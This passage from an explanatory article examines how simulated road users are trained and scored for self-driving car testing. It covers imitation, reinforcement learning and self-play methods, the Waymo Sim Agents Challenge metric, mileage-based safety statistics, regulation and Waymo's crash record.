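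The type should contain only what the driver determines. If one driver in fifty ignores the lights, "not paying attention" belongs in the type, because the simulator can draw it at random without information about how the light will change. The team's method, Robust Type Conditioning, encourages this by using random types for part of the training. No recording matches a random type, so a discriminator scores the resulting behaviour instead. The policy's input doesn't show whether a type came from a recording or from a random draw. If the policy relies on the type to predict the light, it drives unrealistically when the type is random, so it has to learn to use the observed light instead.

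On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the simple version that learned types only from recordings collided in 35.1% of segments, compared with 4.2% for Robust Type Conditioning and 5.4% for MGAIL without types. The simple version still tied for the best score on the distance between what really happened and the closest rollout. Because that score counts only the closest rollout, a simulator can do well on it even if most of its rollouts are useless.

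Robust Type Conditioning also matched the recorded mix of turns and distances travelled better than MGAIL did. The paper reports a 6.4% collision rate for Symphony, but the version tested chose routes without pruning. This limits the comparison, because pruning had produced most of Symphony's improvement in collisions.

### Training the self-driving car itself

The same ideas can also be used to train the self-driving car itself, not just the simulated road users that test it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, including Whiteson, trained a policy for the car on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), another Waymo paper, also applies imitation to the car's planning and cites ViBe and Symphony.

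Lu and colleagues argued that imitation is weakest where safety matters most. Dangerous situations are rare in the recordings, and nothing in an imitation score marks a crash as worse than any other departure from human driving. Clipping a parked car by five centimetres can score almost as well as missing it by five. They therefore combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning and gave the policy a penalty for getting too close to things. For other vehicles the reward is

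R = min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest one. At two metres the reward is 0, and at 40 centimetres it is −0.6. A similar term penalises driving near or over the edge of the road. The reward can be this simple because imitation supplies the rest of normal driving.

To find hard cases, the team trained a model to predict which recorded segments would end in a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove them again. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the human driver.

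| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with the safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the best of the other methods. Across all segments it had no advantage over MGAIL, and it covered noticeably less distance. Some of the extra safety may have come from driving more cautiously. The team found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

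The other road users in this experiment were playback agents, which makes the failure counts harder to interpret. The team examined 40 failures of each method. In 15 of the combined method's failures and six of MGAIL's, a playback vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from its recorded position. Lu and colleagues suggested interactive agents as the next step, which the Symphony work was meant to provide.

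### Predicting movement token by token

Popular simulators still typically rely on simple rules or playback, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). But researchers have moved on from GAIL to methods borrowed from language models and game-playing systems, and they train most of them on Waymo's open dataset.

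A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. SMART, an influential traffic model from 2024, predicts movement in the same way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) explains that each of SMART's tokens stands for half a second of motion from a fixed vocabulary. The model picks a token for every road user at once, the simulator carries out those motions, and the model predicts again.

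The attraction of models such as SMART is that they behave like human drivers. Using the realism score from Waymo's open challenge for simulated road users, Distelzweig and colleagues measured 0.74 for SMART, 0.67 for a rule-based driver, 0.64 for drivers trained by self-play and 0.80 for the recorded traffic itself. But the basic training is still behavioural cloning, with a richer set of actions, so errors compound. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models from the 2024 challenge had collisions in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%.

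Token models also face a version of Symphony's left-turn problem. They often choose only among the few most probable tokens to avoid implausible movements, but this can exclude uncommon, sensible ones. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a wider choice made difficult scenes more realistic but easy ones slightly less realistic. Their system, R1Sim, therefore widens the choice when the next token is harder to predict.

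### Adding reinforcement learning after imitation

R1Sim also applies reinforcement learning after imitation learning, much as Lu and colleagues had combined the two for the self-driving car. Its reward favours staying close to the recording and penalises collisions. This training raised SMART's realism score from 0.759 to 0.768, but added only 0.0001 to the score of a version that other researchers had already improved by further imitation in simulation.

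The argument for using a reward is that it can teach behaviour that rarely appears in the recordings. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Waabi trained simulated drivers partly on invented emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins, for which they had no human examples. They also used imitation because drivers trained with reinforcement learning alone avoided collisions but didn't drive like people.

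Choosing the reward is difficult. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLFTSim* that distance from the recording, a seemingly natural choice, is a poor guide once the simulation has diverged from it. For example, a driver in a near collision should respond to the danger in front of them, and suddenly swerving back to the recorded path would be less realistic.

Ahmadi and colleagues use the realism score itself as the reward. Because the score applies to a group of 32 rollouts, it does not show which of them were good. They therefore leave out one rollout at a time and score the rest. If the score drops without a particular rollout, that rollout was helping and gets a positive reward. Unlike Symphony's pruning, this can favour an uncommon manoeuvre. If the recorded driver turned left and only two of the 32 rollouts did, those two should raise the group's score.

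*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) went further in mixing the two kinds of training. Its system, SMART-R1, is trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning, then imitation again, and reached the top of the 2025 challenge. With all these methods, a policy can earn reward by driving in ways people don't, so R1Sim and RLFTSim both penalise the policy for moving too far from the original imitation model.

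### Learning to drive without human examples

In self-play, which uses no imitation, one policy controls every vehicle in the scene and learns by trial and error among copies of itself. In the 2025 work by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, a car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. After a day's training on one graphics processor, the cars reached 99.8% of their destinations in 10,000 new scenes, with collisions and road departures together below 0.8%. Removing each car when it arrived made the task somewhat easier.

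The argument for self-play is that it causes fewer needless crashes, which leaves engineers fewer false alarms to check. But this reward doesn't require a car to drive like a person. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that such a car could reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Drivers trained by self-play can also adapt too closely to each other. Distelzweig and colleagues trained such drivers for 100 billion steps. The drivers caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves but roughly ten times as many among rule-based drivers, and longer training did not close the gap.

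Several groups have therefore brought some human driving back into training. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues adjust the weight given to resembling human driving relative to reaching the destination. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested how little human data was enough. They trained a small behavioural-cloning model on 30 minutes of driving, then penalised the self-play policy whenever its action probabilities differed from that model's. Among replayed human traffic, collisions that were the policy's fault fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for SMART, which was trained on the whole Waymo dataset. However, departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and with only ten minutes of human data the total number of collisions increased.

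Thirty minutes is less than a twentieth of the footage ViBe needed. It seems to be enough to teach a policy the ordinary conventions of the road, but it is unlikely to include many drivers who run a red light.

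## What simulated road users contribute to safety evidence

Developers can test whether a self-driving car is safe by driving it and counting the crashes, but the worst crashes are so rare, even among human drivers, that this takes a very long time. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles a developer would need.

### How many miles are enough

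Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a developer has to drive so far that a car with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

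This would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and more if the car is safer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives a requirement of only about 4 million miles without one. A developer with a large fleet can therefore answer questions about injuries years before questions about deaths.

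The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, while developers keep changing the software. Strictly, each new version starts the count again.

Simulation avoids the wait and lets an engineer test two versions of the software in identical scenes. But even a small error in how the simulated road users behave can greatly affect the results.

### Slightly too polite

Suppose the car under test cuts into a gap in the next lane 1,000 times, each time with another driver coming up behind the gap. Real drivers yield in 900 cases, and 5% of the other 100 end in a crash, which makes 5 crashes. The simulated drivers yield slightly too often, in 950 cases. That leaves 50 cases where they don't yield, so the simulation produces 2.5 crashes.

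An error of five percentage points in how often drivers yield has halved the estimated risk. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. A million simulated cut-ins would produce about 2,500 crashes, with a random error of only about 100 either way, while the same number in real traffic would produce 5,000.

Comparisons between software versions can still be accurate despite this kind of error. If a new version crashes in 4% of the unyielding cases instead of 5%, simulated crashes fall from 2.5 to 2 and real crashes fall from 5 to 4, a 20% reduction in both.

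Now suppose the new version abandons the manoeuvre more readily. It crashes in only 2% of the cases where the other driver doesn't yield, but its abrupt return to its own lane causes a crash in 0.2% of the cases where the other driver had yielded. Crashes fall from 5 to 3.8 in real traffic but rise from 2.5 to 2.9 in the simulator. The simulator has too few drivers who don't yield, so an engineer who trusted it would reject the safer version.

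### Scoring realism

Developers therefore need a way to measure how closely simulated road users resemble real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a Waymo paper that Whiteson co-wrote, introduced the most widely used test, a public contest.

An entrant gets a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, and has to simulate the next 8 seconds for every road user in the scene. There can be up to 128 of them, including pedestrians and cyclists. The entrant submits 32 rollouts of each scene, because the same start can lead to several believable futures. The organisers then take nine measurements:

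- for motion: speed, acceleration, rate of turn, and how quickly the rate of turn changes;
- for interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs;
- for road position: distance to the edge of the road, and whether the road user leaves it.

For each measurement, the organisers make a histogram of the simulated values. The likelihood is the share of those values that fall in the same bar as the recorded value. If 40% of a simulated car's speeds fall in the same bar as the real car's speed at one moment, and 10% do at the next, the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.1. The organisers average the logarithms of the likelihoods and convert the result back, which gives 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.25. A model's score therefore drops sharply if its simulations almost never include something that the real driver did.

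A weighted average of the nine results, taken over all scenes, gives one score between 0 and 1. In 2023, collisions and road departures counted double. The method gives higher scores to varied rollouts. One of Waymo's baseline models scored 11% higher with 32 different rollouts than with 32 identical ones.

A perfectly realistic simulation would still score below 1, because the histogram pools all 8 seconds and a car that speeds up and slows down spreads its values over several bars. When Montali and colleagues submitted the real recordings as if they were simulations, the recordings scored 0.722. The best entrant in their 2023 ranking scored 0.645, and simulated road users that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287.

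Later scores are much higher, partly because the scoring has changed. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.3985 on the 2025 test server for simulated road users that keep a constant speed and heading, although they are no more realistic than before. The top three methods in a table Wang and colleagues published in March 2026 scored between 0.7684 and 0.7688. That is higher than real recordings scored in 2023, so the two sets of scores can't be on the same scale.

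### What a high score leaves open

The score is an average over mostly uneventful driving, so a model could do very badly in the situations a safety tester cares about and still rank near the top. Suppose near-crashes make up one scene in a thousand, and a model's score in those scenes drops from 0.77 to 0.37. Its overall score falls by 0.0004, which is the difference between first and third place in Wang and colleagues' table.

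Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain few examples of very bad driving to test against, and that several entrants designed their methods to avoid collisions. They point out that some drivers are distracted, and that a poor self-driving car ought to crash into some of them in simulation. Latent Logic's team had the same difficulty at Purmerend, where they discarded every track that contained a collision.

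Errors in the recordings can make safer behaviour score worse. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise made a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A model trained to avoid such collisions scored much lower than one that sometimes reproduced the apparent collision. Similar cases made up about 6% of the scenes checked, and the organisers indicated they would revise the scoring for 2025.

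Simulated drivers can therefore rank differently on realism than on collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues gave a version of SMART, the token-based traffic model, a realism score of 0.755, against 0.725 for drivers trained by self-play with a little human data. SMART nevertheless collided more often and reached fewer of its destinations. A tester might choose SMART for typical traffic, or the self-play drivers to reduce false alarms.

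A larger gap is that the challenge doesn't test how simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar self-driving car, as a safety test would. Entrants simulate Waymo's car along with all the other road users, and the score compares the result with what that car did in the recording. Montali and colleagues suggest adding a test with an unfamiliar car. The challenge also leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts, such as a child who steps out from behind a bus.

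Distelzweig and colleagues show that a driving system's score can depend heavily on the simulated traffic around it. They tested systems in 1,000 difficult scenes and scored each system out of 100. A system got zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. One system trained by self-play scored 59.5 among drivers trained in the same way, 48.5 among SMART's drivers and 38.8 among playback agents. It led a system based on SMART by 26 points in self-play traffic and by one point among playback agents. A score therefore means little unless the tester also reports which simulated drivers were used.

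### How Waymo uses simulation to approve software

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new driving software. Some concern cybersecurity or how the company handles known faults. Simulated road users matter most for two of the others.

In collision avoidance testing, another road user creates a dangerous situation and Waymo compares its software's response with that of a reference driver. One reference driver is a model of an unimpaired human who is already looking at the danger. The software must reach a minimum score in each group of situations, with separate groups for conflicts with other vehicles and with people such as cyclists and pedestrians.

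To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions the software would have per million miles, at each level of severity, and compares the estimate with human crash rates. It combines collisions that happened on the road with simulations of how other events, including near misses, might have turned out. This estimate is more vulnerable to the cut-in problem than the collision avoidance test, which measures how the car responds to bad behaviour that an engineer can specify. A collision rate also depends on how often people behave badly and what they do next.

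Favarò and colleagues say that the twelve results cannot currently be combined into a complete numerical total, so senior Waymo staff weigh them together and a safety board decides. The board can also limit a release to certain places or a certain number of miles, and Waymo then checks whether the cars perform as predicted. The paper gives no pass marks, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not how demanding it is.

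Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths, because it has driven too few miles to study them directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of one of the people involved. By Waymo's account, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the one who had to respond. The 82% is more informative, because replacing a driver who ran a red light with software that stops at red lights largely removes the cause of the crash. Both figures come from crashes that humans had, so they don't cover crashes that only a self-driving car would cause.

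Waymo's newest simulator, the World Model, can generate new situations as well as reconstruct real ones. Waymo (2026) introduced it in February and built it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a system that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces the camera images and lidar readings that the car would receive, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. They can also rerun a real drive to see, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a driver going the wrong way.

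These scenes can expose faults that would otherwise be missed, and one failure in a plausible scene is enough to show that a fault exists. They can't show how often wrong-way drivers appear on real roads, because an engineer chose to put one in the scene. Waymo published demonstrations of the World Model without measurements of how accurately its road users behave.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

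Regulators who accept simulated results must judge whether they are credible. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, allows simulation as evidence. The manufacturer must show what the simulator is meant to cover, that it is valid for the situation in question and that its results agree with physical tests. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these rules, also has guidelines for assessing a simulator's credibility based on what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the task.

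The simulated car is much easier to check against physical tests than the simulated people around it. An engineer can measure a braking distance on a track and compare it with the simulated one, but a dummy cyclist on a rail can't show whether simulated cyclists swerve as often as real ones. To check that, the manufacturer would need recordings of real traffic that were not used in training, preferably from the roads where the car will operate.

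Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It sets no accuracy standard for simulators, and OmniCAV's planned driving test was meant to fill this sort of gap. Crash statistics can't fully settle whether a car meets the British standard, because they include drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive. A simulation can compare the car directly with a careful driver, if the model of that driver is accurate.

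### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo now has enough miles for some direct answers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
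|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo estimates the first difference at 841 fewer injury crashes. The company did its own analysis, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. The human injury rate is corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, also shows an 82% reduction.

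An outside study had broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures, which run to 2026 and count injuries, show a large reduction in Austin too.

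Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies with the kind of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they depend heavily on how the following driver reacts, so a simulator needs realistic following drivers to predict them.

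The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about deaths. The total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and a car that never changes, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He said that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions of the car that Waymo no longer operates. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison.

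The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had problems in November 2026. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city but continued to operate on other streets.

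Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its crash rate even if the analysis had covered freeways. A simulator could have revealed the fault, but only if it included a sufficiently realistic closure and patrol cars that behaved as they do when holding back traffic. Ordinary recordings seldom show that behaviour. Similar incidents had already led to a pause in freeway rides in May. Waymo changed its software and procedures and began restoring the rides in late July, but it took more real closures to show that the changes weren't enough.
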